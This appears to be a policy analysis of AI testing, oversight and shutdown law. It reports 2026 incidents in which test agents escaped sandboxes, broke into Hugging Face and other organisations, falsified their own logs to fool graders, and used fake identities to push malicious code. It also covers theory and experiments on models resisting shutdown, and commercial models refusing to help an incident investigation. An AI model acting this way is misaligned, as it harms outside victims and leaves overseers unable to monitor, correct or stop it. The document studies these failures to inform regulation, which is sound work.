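Regulators have already dealt with a product that could detect when it was being tested. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of equipping diesel cars with software that detected official laboratory tests and fully reduced emissions only during them. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University had noticed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust gases during ordinary driving.

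The European Union kept its laboratory tests for cars and, from September 2017, also required road tests for new models. It had begun preparing the road-test rules before the scandal. For AI models, tests built from real conversations and monitoring during use follow the same principle of measuring a product where people use it.

But Volkswagen's engineers had installed the software deliberately. Investigators could find it, prosecutors could charge the people responsible, and the company could replace it. A model can learn to recognise tests as a by-product of training, without anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic writing a program to do so. A ban on installing test-detecting software would not cover this, but a rule about results would. The emissions limit binds a manufacturer whether or not anyone meant to exceed it, and lawmakers could similarly require a model to behave in use as it did in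 its safety tests.

Road tests are also cheap, and they are safe because a diesel that fails one releases only a little extra exhaust. But a fully realistic test of an agent that could disable a hospital's computers would put the hospital at risk.

### Legal duties that survive

Providers can fulfil several duties even when tests cannot predict what a model will do. These include keeping logs, reporting incidents, restricting what an agent can access and preserving evidence for courts. Such duties become more important as tests become less informative. Lawmakers could strengthen them by requiring that agents be unable to alter their own logs.

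Laws that require testing before release remain useful mainly for finding failures. If a model breaks a rule in a test, the developer can investigate the failure. Anthropic explains that the significance of such a failure depends on whether a similar situation could arise in real use and whether the model would behave the same way there. A clean result needs more context, so the developer should report how many independent tests it ran, how often the model seemed to recognise them, and how much recognition changed its behaviour. EU rules already require tests to be a reasonable guide to behaviour outside testing, so the AI Office could ask for these figures without a new law.

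Auditors who repeat a developer's tests face the same limitation, because a model that recognised the tests the first time will probably recognise them again.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires systems to perform consistently throughout their lives, and this requirement remains partly valid for advanced models. Once a provider has enough records from real use, it can show that a system is consistent with respect to common errors. Before release, it can only predict this. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by requiring developers to start agents on tasks whose effects people can reverse and to extend their permissions as their records grow, although a good record on meeting notes is weak evidence of how an agent will handle payroll.

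Stanovsky and colleagues propose that a person oversee and take responsibility for every high-risk use of a model, however well the model scores, and that other uses carry warning labels. Their ban on autonomous high-risk decisions is a sensible response to the difficulty of predicting a model's behaviour, because it limits what the model can do by itself. It works less well if the person approves the model's decisions without checking them. They recognise this danger but leave its solution to future research.

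The duty least likely to remain valid is one that requires developers to prove, before release, that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that fewer than one task in a million ends in disaster would take about three million realistic opportunities for a catastrophe, which no developer can stage. A regulator that insists on a risk that low will have to judge the barriers around the model instead.

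## Whether people noticed and stopped AI agents in the 2026 incidents

When the barriers around a model fail, people are protected only if somebody notices in time. In 2026, agents in cybersecurity tests run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) acted against real people and organisations. Staff needed up to three days at AISI, nine days at OpenAI and about three months at Anthropic to understand what was happening. Once they understood, they began ending the tests within a day.

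### The warnings OpenAI received

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, could attack computer systems. It had trained the research model to be very persistent and did not plan to release it. The agents' tasks came from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. To see the models' full abilities, OpenAI tested them without the filters that block dangerous requests in its products. It ran the agents in isolated environments without direct internet access.

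Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model. Agents rarely gave up on such tasks. Instead, they looked for ways to cheat. They exchanged messages through an internal server that supplied them with software. They also reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for information about the tests.

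METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The internal model powered about 95% of the agents involved. The agents copied four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and obtained credentials for several of its systems. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seem to relate to the tests.

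OpenAI had several chances to prevent this:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a message for other agents on the internal server |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server; around this time an OpenAI team sees agents' messages and forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights on the server |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to an ExploitGym test and advise that the test need not stop |
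| 5 July | After the server fails, staff discover the intrusion and take the server offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which shuts them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who is responsible |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start ending the tests |
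| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

The alert of 27 June is the most instructive. The monitoring tool worked, and the staff who investigated correctly concluded that agents in a test were using the server to pass messages. They did not recognise what the agents might do next, and although they had the power to stop the test, they saw no need to.

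On 5 July, staff reacted more strongly. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. But less than two days after a rebuilt server came online, agents had found another way to the internet. The incident managers still did not realise how important the messages between agents were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

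By 17 July, Hugging Face had made the intrusion public, and OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI took three more days to discover that its own agents were responsible.

### How the attack ended

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its detection software uses a language model to separate real threats from routine alarms, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The agents first extracted confidential data from its servers early on Saturday 11 July, and the company cut off their access on Monday. It has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day.

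Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and find out what the intruder had done, which took hours instead of days. Safeguards meant to keep models under control briefly obstructed the investigation. The commercial models Hugging Face tried first refused to help, because their safety filters could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a model with published weights that it could run on its own computers.

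The attack was already weakening when Hugging Face shut the agents out. METR found that many of the agents' runs had ended early on 12 July, including those of every central coordinator it identified, but could not determine why. The attack had been over for six days when OpenAI's staff began stopping the tests.

By then, agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. An alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents took control of part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets. These included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, the kind of system staff rely on to know when to intervene.

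Staff also found it harder to stop the model than to stop the tests. They reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the internal model's family, but later found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert. A shutdown requirement like the one in California's vetoed SB 1047 works only if the developer knows where every copy of the model is.

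### Records that the agents tried to alter

Investigators could reconstruct much of what happened because OpenAI had kept records of the agents' actions and reasoning. But METR found that at least 20% of the agents whose records it examined showed an interest in tampering with those records. About 7% of the records contained false entries, which showed an agent running one command when it had actually run another.

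The agents were trying to fool the software that scored the test. They wrote that the software would check for cheating, although OpenAI had not built such a check. Every false entry that METR found was a small experiment and easy to recognise, but METR could not rule out that it had missed subtler ones.

OpenAI says in its technical report that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs used by its graders and monitors, but METR found altered entries in the records OpenAI gave it. Both could be true if the monitors use a different record from the one METR received. A regulator would need to know which record was reliable before accepting either as evidence.

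METR's investigation had serious limits. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. There were more than a thousand very long records, too many for them to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but was not confident it would have detected them. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential information from the published report. METR says these removals left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise.

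The investigation did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The Decoder reports that METR wants fuller inquiries to trace misbehaviour to particular stages of training and to check whether a developer's remedies address the cause. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months. Even the short inquiry used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free but few victims could afford.

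### Anthropic's search through old records

On 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began reviewing records of its past cybersecurity evaluations, in which Claude models had to find hidden data in networks that were supposed to be simulated. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

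The incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. Anthropic suspended all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day the review began, when it saw signs that models might have had internet access. By the next day it had identified all three incidents, and it notified the organisations on 27 July. Chan (2026) reports in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* that two of them had not noticed anything.

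The earliest of these incidents took place in April. Anthropic overlooked it for about three months, then found it within two days of starting to look. Rep. Casar's office in the US House of Representatives complained in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That may be too harsh, since a later review might have found them, but Anthropic started its review only after a competitor had disclosed a similar failure.

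Anthropic says in its later assessment that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe either. It has since added a test in which a faulty task has no permitted solution, similar to the impossible tasks that preceded the attack on Hugging Face. Adding it was sensible, but the test covers a problem that Anthropic now knows about.

### The institute's 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two simulated networks that AISI uses to measure agents' hacking skills. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times, with their developers' filters against hacking switched off, and gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

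In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

This activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. No system was monitoring the agents' behaviour during the tests. AISI concedes that such monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

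AISI stopped its agents faster than the two companies did, but the software project was safe mainly because its maintainer was careful. AISI says that in several cases the agents only narrowly failed, and that human vigilance stopped them rather than any technical barrier. If the maintainer had accepted the code on the first day, AISI's quick response on the fourth day would have been much less useful.

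| Tester | When agents acted against outsiders | When the tester recognised it | How the tester found out | How quickly staff acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11–13 July, at Hugging Face | 20 July | An alert about agents attacking its own systems, then contact with Hugging Face | Began ending the tests 5½ hours after the alert |
| Anthropic | From April | By 24 July | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Suspended tests on the day the review began |
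| AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | General security monitoring | Ended all runs within about an hour |

Outsiders may have to wait even longer to learn of an incident. On 18 June, an AI agent entered a portal of Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older and disabled people. The government was not told until 10 September, 84 days later. Such a delay includes both the time taken to notice an intrusion and the time taken to report it.

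### Agents out of control or badly designed tests

These three incidents can be read in two ways, and neither reading fits all of them equally well. One is that agents exceeded their authority while their makers failed to notice. The other is that people set up tests badly, switched off safeguards on purpose, and then contained the consequences.

The attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence for the first reading. OpenAI had isolated its agents, but they got out by exploiting previously unknown weaknesses. The chair of the US Federal Trade Commission has said that the systems were following instructions, but METR found that the instructions told agents to use only the specified weakness. Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours before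 the attack took part.

OpenAI's tests also had design faults. Many agents received impossible tasks, and they could all reach the same server. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that agents were more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure when it added the instructions and software it uses in its products. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously. This evidence suggests that an ordinary customer's agent is less likely to carry out a similar attack, but it does not show that OpenAI contained this one, and the company's first attempt to do so, on 5 July, failed within days.

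The second reading is strongest in Anthropic's case. Anthropic says its models had internet access because another company's test environment was misconfigured. The models acted as though the real systems were part of the simulation. A person in a realistic training exercise might make the same mistake if the organisers had connected the exercise to a real company's network.

The misconfiguration does not fully explain what happened. According to the letter from Casar's office, which quotes Anthropic, Mythos 5 correctly identified that publishing a software package "would be a real-world attack if its environment were real", but then concluded that it was still in a simulation. The misconfiguration gave the model access to real systems, but a safer model would have stopped when it was unsure whether they were real. The misconfiguration also does not explain why Anthropic took so long to notice.

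AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so none of them escaped. It had not told them what they must not do with that access. Some runs also contained a faulty instruction that made the task seem impossible to complete within its limits. Pinsent Masons reports that AISI's technical report lists five possible contributing factors, including the disabled safeguards. But some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended, so faulty instructions cannot be the whole explanation.

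The second reading therefore explains how agents got the opportunity to cause harm better than it explains what they did with that opportunity. An ordinary testing program that gained internet access by mistake would not invent programmers to vouch for its code. People can foresee most of what such a program would do online, so a misconfigured setting is less dangerous. When the program is an agent, a mistake in the test environment can lead it to take actions that nobody on the staff has considered.

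Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, reported it to law enforcement, and disclosed it five days before OpenAI named its models as the cause, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to advertise the models' power, but that is hard to believe of this incident.

### Why the incidents do not give a failure rate

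These cases don't give a consistent estimate of how often agents get out of control. Two of the testers published how many runs they examined, and their rates differ by a factor of roughly 1,900. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six in which a model had entered real systems, or about one in 23,500, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. AISI found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12.

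The two figures measure different things. Anthropic counted break-ins across many varied tests, whereas AISI counted a broader range of unauthorised actions during one hard challenge with open internet access. The rate of misbehaviour also differed by model. Both of Sol's actions occurred in a single run, so Mythos 5 must have misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs (21%), compared with one of 35 (3%) for Sol.

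Even within AISI's test, the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. If that agent had behaved well, some of the later ones might have too, so the nine bad runs are weaker evidence about Mythos 5 than nine unrelated failures would be.

OpenAI's case is even harder to express as a rate. METR says only that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. The 1,200 that used the message board would be 6% of 20,000 agents but 1.3% of 90,000. The agents also recruited one another, so it is unclear whether to count 1,200 failures or one very large one.

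None of these figures applies to ordinary use, because the testers had removed safeguards that customers' agents normally have and had set tasks that involved attacking computers. AISI has seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests, which is mildly reassuring if people have looked carefully. To estimate how often agents take unauthorised actions in ordinary use, a developer would have to check the records of a random sample of customers' agents and publish the number of runs with and without such actions.

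Disclosures are also a poor guide to which developer is safest. Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two companies' announcements within nine days do not establish an industry-wide pattern. A developer that has never reviewed its records has nothing to disclose, so it may look safer than Anthropic, which searched 141,006 runs. If lawmakers penalised developers for each incident they reported, they would discourage developers from looking for incidents.

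### Stop buttons and the duty to notice

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers be able to detect anomalies and stop the system. It did not govern these tests, but it is a useful standard for judging them. All three testers could stop their agents once they decided to. OpenAI paused training for 11 days after a model gained limited internet access on 20 September, which shows that the company could stop much more than a single test.

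The failures were therefore largely, but not entirely, failures of observation, if observation includes understanding what an alert means. Staff took ten days to shut down the last version of OpenAI's internal model, and the repairs of 5 July did not hold. A developer may also notice an agent quickly and still be too late, because stopping the agent does not retrieve copied files.

A law that required only a working stop button would have changed little, because OpenAI's staff had one and decided on 27 June not to use it. A better rule would require staff to stop the activity after a serious alert unless they can promptly show that the alert is false. OpenAI has since adopted a version of this rule for its most severe alerts. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The company is also working on software that would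 end a test automatically if nobody responds.

This rule will sometimes interrupt harmless work. In a hypothetical case, if a developer receives 10 serious alerts a week, nine of them false, and each false alert stops a test for two hours, it loses 18 hours of testing a week. That is a small loss if the tenth alert is like the one of 27 June, which came two weeks before the breach. But if the tool raised 1,000 false alerts a week, staff would have a strong incentive to dismiss them without investigating, and the developer would have to improve the tool before the rule could work.

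Regular reviews would help catch incidents that trigger no alert. Anthropic's search took two days, so a similar monthly review would probably have uncovered the April incident by the end of May. The law could require such reviews wherever agents might reach outside systems. It should not leave detection to the victims, since two of the three victims in Anthropic's incidents never noticed.

Reporting deadlines have a similar weakness. Under the EU's Code of Practice, OpenAI's five days to report the breach began only on 20 July, more than seven weeks after one of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission. If developers also had to report such near misses, and the five days had begun with the 27 June alert, OpenAI would have had to tell the regulator by 2 July, nine days before its agents broke into Hugging Face. But the regulator might have judged the alert harmless, as OpenAI's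 own staff did.

OpenAI says its current monitoring, which examines agents' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about cheating and about one another, but OpenAI made the claim in hindsight, when it knew what to look for. The monitoring will also work less well on models whose reasoning is harder to follow, such as GPT-6 Astra.

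## Whether a more capable system can be kept under control in principle

In 2026, staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI were able to stop their agents once they decided to. A more capable system might prevent people from stopping it. If every such system would, developers could not comply with a law requiring them to keep it under control, however good their engineering. Researchers in decision theory and the theory of computation have tried to work out whether control is impossible in principle.

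### Why almost any goal can favour staying switched on

A machine doesn't need a survival instinct to have a reason to avoid shutdown. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies, or "drives", including self-preservation, unless these are "explicitly counteracted".

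*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that a system with a goal that extends into the future can usually do more for that goal if it is still running later. The system therefore has a reason to keep running, even if its designers placed no value on its survival. This reasoning does not depend on what the goal is, so it applies to a system that looks for new medicines as much as to one that counts grains of sand. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, because many different goals favour the same intermediate steps.

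Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of completing a month-long project if it keeps running, and the project has a 20% chance of success if people switch the agent off and finish the work themselves. If they are 50% likely to switch it off, the project's chance of success is 55%. Disabling the switch raises this to 90%. An agent that ranked plans only by the project's chance of success would disable the switch.

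Software that can copy itself has less reason to protect any one copy than to protect its goals, as Bostrom points out. Such an agent might let people shut down one copy but resist attempts to retrain it or find its other copies.

The argument applies only to a system that plans far enough ahead for a shutdown to matter, has information about its off switch, and can interfere with it. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess and Go at a superhuman level but has no information about its off switch and no means of disabling it. A highly capable system therefore need not resist shutdown. This offers little reassurance about AI agents, because companies deliberately give them long tasks, knowledge of the world and access to other software.

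The argument also assumes that no other goal outweighs staying on. Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an agent may have several goals, including respecting people's wishes, and that staying on may serve one goal but conflict with another.

Some theorists have tried to avoid this objection by studying goals in general. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considered agents with randomly selected desires and found a bias towards keeping those desires, as Bostrom expected. But developers do not choose goals at random, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues, against similar theorems by Turner and colleagues, that what most possible goals would favour is weak evidence of how a particular agent will behave.

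The argument is still a good reason to expect some resistance from agents that plan over long periods. But Omohundro's qualification matters for the law, because if developers can counteract a tendency, a regulator can require them to do so.

### The off-switch game

One way to counteract it is to build a machine that is uncertain about what people want. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled a robot that is considering an action but does not know the action's value to a person, *u*. The robot has three options:

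- It can bypass the person and act at once, which yields *u*.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can defer by proposing the action and waiting while the person either allows it or switches the robot off.

A person who always judges correctly allows helpful actions and blocks harmful ones. Deferring to her is therefore at least as good, on average, as the better of the other two options:

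E[max(*u*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*u*], 0)

E is the average over the values the robot considers possible. Suppose it estimates a 60% chance that *u* is +10 and a 40% chance that it is −20. Acting yields −2 on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20), and switching off yields 0. Deferring yields 6, because the person allows the action in the 60% of cases where it helps and blocks it in the rest. The robot does best by leaving the switch alone, even without a rule requiring it to obey.

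The result can change if the person makes mistakes. Let *e* be the share of decisions that the robot expects her to get wrong, and suppose it is now 95% sure that *u* is +10. Acting yields 8.5. Deferring yields 9.5 − 10.5*e*, because her mistakes block some helpful actions and allow some harmful ones. Deferring is then better only if *e* is below about 9.5%. As the robot becomes more confident, it takes fewer mistakes to make ignoring her the better choice:

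| Robot's confidence that *u* is +10 | Acting yields | Deferring to a perfect judge yields | Deferring is best if she errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% of the time |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

It is sometimes sensible for a system to ignore a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But an adult supervising a very capable system may look much like the toddler to that system, and she cannot easily tell whether its confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct, while an under-confident one will be ineffective.

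This limits how far the game can support a legal duty of control. The stop button in Article 14 has to work even when the overseer is mistaken, but the robot in the game leaves its switch alone only while it expects to benefit from the human's judgement. Developers can weaken the incentive to resist by making sure that a system does not overestimate its own knowledge, but they still need a switch that the system cannot disable.

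The model is also very simple. It covers a single decision and assumes that the robot aims to benefit the person and can learn about *u* only from her. If it had other sources of information, the robot might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

Later work relaxed some of these assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) lets the person and the machine each have private information, and finds that giving either of them more information can make the machine defer to the person either more or less. Better observability therefore does not guarantee better control, even over a machine designed to help.

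### Preferences that leave the off switch alone

Thornley, a philosopher, approaches the problem through an agent's preferences. Here, an agent "prefers" one outcome to another only in the sense that it acts as if it did. He looks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

He proves that these requirements conflict with several conditions that seem harmless. One is completeness, which means that for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Another is transitivity, which means that if the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C. The agent's ranking of two outcomes must also not depend on what else is available.

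Thornley illustrates the conflict with an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in a run. The run is short if someone presses the shutdown button and long otherwise. When runs are the same length, the agent prefers more facts. Suppose it is indifferent between three facts in a short run and three in a long run. It must then prefer four facts in a long run to three in a short one, which gives it a reason to prevent the shutdown. If the long run would produce only two facts and the short run three, it has a reason to cause the shutdown. The agent can be indifferent in at most six of the 36 possible pairings of a short run with a long one.

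Patience makes an agent harder to control. An agent is useful for long projects only if it is patient, meaning that it accepts less now in return for more later. Thornley proves that such an agent will sometimes also sacrifice some of its goal now to influence whether its shutdown button is pressed later, and a more patient agent will sacrifice more.

Thornley explores giving up the completeness condition. Suppose a student has no preference between a career in law and one in music. If she were exactly indifferent, an extra £100 in salary for one career would make her prefer it, but most people would still have no preference. Thornley calls this kind of incomparability a preferential gap. An agent with such gaps between short and long runs could prefer five facts to four in runs of equal length and still have no preference about when people shut it down. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty,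 Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also rejects completeness and combines this with the uncertainty of the off-switch game.

Cullen and colleagues have since trained small agents on this principle in a simple grid game, where the agents collect coins and can press a button to make the game longer. The agents learned to choose almost at random between short and long games, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whichever they chose. Thorstad objects that this reduces performance too much. If a short game offered one coin and a long one 100, such an agent would collect 50.5 coins on average, about half as many as an ordinary agent. That might be acceptable for an agent that helps run a power grid, but few people would pay for a travel agent that worked this way.

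Thorstad also thinks the theorems make the problem look harder than it is. An agent could prefer to keep running until somebody asks it to stop, much as his dog likes to eat disgusting things it finds on walks but drops them when told to. The request would be evidence that continuing might do harm, and an agent trained to respect people's wishes would also be averse to resisting it. Thornley's first theorem excludes this aversion by assuming that the agent is indifferent to whether it has tried to manipulate its shutdown button.

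Thornley anticipated this kind of objection and doubts that developers could become confident that they had trained an aversion general and strong enough to work in all likely circumstances. Thorstad may be right that such an agent is possible, but a developer with a legal duty of control would have to show that it had built one.

An agent that meets all the conditions of Thornley's theorems will often interfere with its off switch, so a safety case could state which condition the agent violates and give evidence that it does.

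### How current models respond to a request to stop

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), which Thornley co-wrote, tested how seven models respond when told to stop. It inserted a shutdown request partway through records of agents at work and tracked what each model did next. The model could check a digital signature to see whether the request was genuine. Over 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% in real developers' sessions. The highest failure rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B.

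In the developers' sessions, about 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models wrote that the task came first or was nearly finished. This fits the instrumental argument, but the models may just have learned in training to complete their tasks. Most tests did not execute the models' commands, so they show that a model would have kept working but not that it would have disabled a switch.

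Whether a model allows itself to be shut down depends heavily on how people word and deliver the request. Thorstad describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which three leading models avoided a shutdown script in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Google DeepMind researchers later eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining exactly how to comply.

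A model that obeys every request to stop is easy to sabotage. When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check for shutdown requests and hid fake requests in files, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32. Claude Fable 5 stopped for only one, but it also failed to comply with 23% of genuine requests on the harder set of tasks. When it could check the signature, it complied with every genuine request on those tasks.

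A written request to stop is therefore a poor substitute for a stop button. If 1.4% of 1,200 agents ignored the request, about 17 would keep working. Operators need a way to end the program or cut its access that works however the model responds, and regulators could test for one directly.

### The argument from computability

Some researchers argue that mathematics rules out control of a superintelligence, whatever its preferences. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which appeared in a journal in 2021, base their argument on a result from the 1930s. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually finish or run forever. The argument has four steps:

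1. Suppose a checker could always tell correctly whether a program would harm people.
2. Take any program and write a new one that runs it in isolation and then, if it finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people only if the original program finishes, so the checker's answer reveals whether the original finishes.
4. No procedure can determine that for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

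Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as blocking a program when there is reason to predict harm and allowing it otherwise. They conclude that nobody can guarantee containment of a superintelligence that can run any program on any input.

But this applies only to a checker that must be right about every possible program. A more cautious checker could reject any program it cannot prove safe. It would block some harmless programs, but a regulator might accept that.

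People can also settle particular cases of a problem that no general method can solve. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss "busy beavers", the tiny programs that write the most symbols before stopping. No general method can identify them, and in 2016 nobody knew whether the best program found with five internal states was the best possible. In 2024 an online collaboration proved that it was, although the six-state case remains open.

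Alfonseca and colleagues concede that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those for scheduling trains. They think similar restrictions would make a superintelligence useless against problems like epidemics and climate change. A developer could, however, leave the model unrestricted and verify a barrier around it, such as a short program that rejects every payment above €1,000 whatever the model computes. This works only for harms that a simple rule can describe, which excludes persuasive but dangerous advice.

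The proof also concerns predicting what a program will do, not interrupting it. It may be impossible to tell whether a program will ever finish by itself, but a timer that cuts the power after an hour will stop it, provided the program cannot reach the timer or copy itself elsewhere. The proof therefore does not undermine a legal duty to provide a stop button. It would make it impossible to meet a duty to predict correctly whether any conceivable program is harmful, but neither the AI Act nor the American state laws impose such a duty.

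### Yampolskiy's case and tolerable risk

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues more broadly that people can make advanced AI safer but never completely safe. He concentrates on what he considers the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself. He accepts that people can fully control a simple program that plays noughts and crosses. He also argues that nobody has shown the control problem to be solvable, and that computer scientists normally establish that a problem is solvable before investing in a solution.

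Part of the difficulty is deciding what control means. Yampolskiy imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop. A car that obeyed literally might stop in the middle of a motorway, while one that first looked for a safe place would be using its own judgement. The more judgement people leave to a system, the less they directly control it. Article 14 has the same tension because it requires a halt in a "safe state".

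The lack of a known solution does not prove that none exists. Yampolskiy himself quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every design anyone could think of, so a single counterexample would refute it. Yampolskiy's conclusion that AI cannot be "100% Safe" is also weaker than it sounds, because no complex technology is completely safe. Aviation regulators, for example, accept a potentially catastrophic type of failure in a large aircraft if engineers show that it is likely to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours.

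Degrees of safety matter even where humanity's survival is at stake, although Yampolskiy replies that in such cases "there is no such thing as partial safety". A 0.1% annual chance of catastrophe amounts to about a 10% chance over a century, while an annual chance of one in a million amounts to only 0.01%. He is right that the usual tolerances for consumer products would be far too loose, and that people could not learn from repeated failures as aviation investigators do.

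A legal standard of tolerable risk is also of little use if nobody can estimate the risk. Pre-release tests cannot show that a model is extremely unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but engineers can estimate some risks of the equipment around it, such as the chance that a power switch will fail.

Yampolskiy's burden of proof is therefore more useful to lawmakers than his claim of impossibility. A regulator could require a developer to show that people can restrict and stop a particular system, and would not have to decide whether every future system can be controlled. This may be just an engineering problem if the system has narrow permissions and an independent off switch. The problem may have no solution if the system can copy itself and improve its own design, and in that case the regulator would have to refuse permission to build it.
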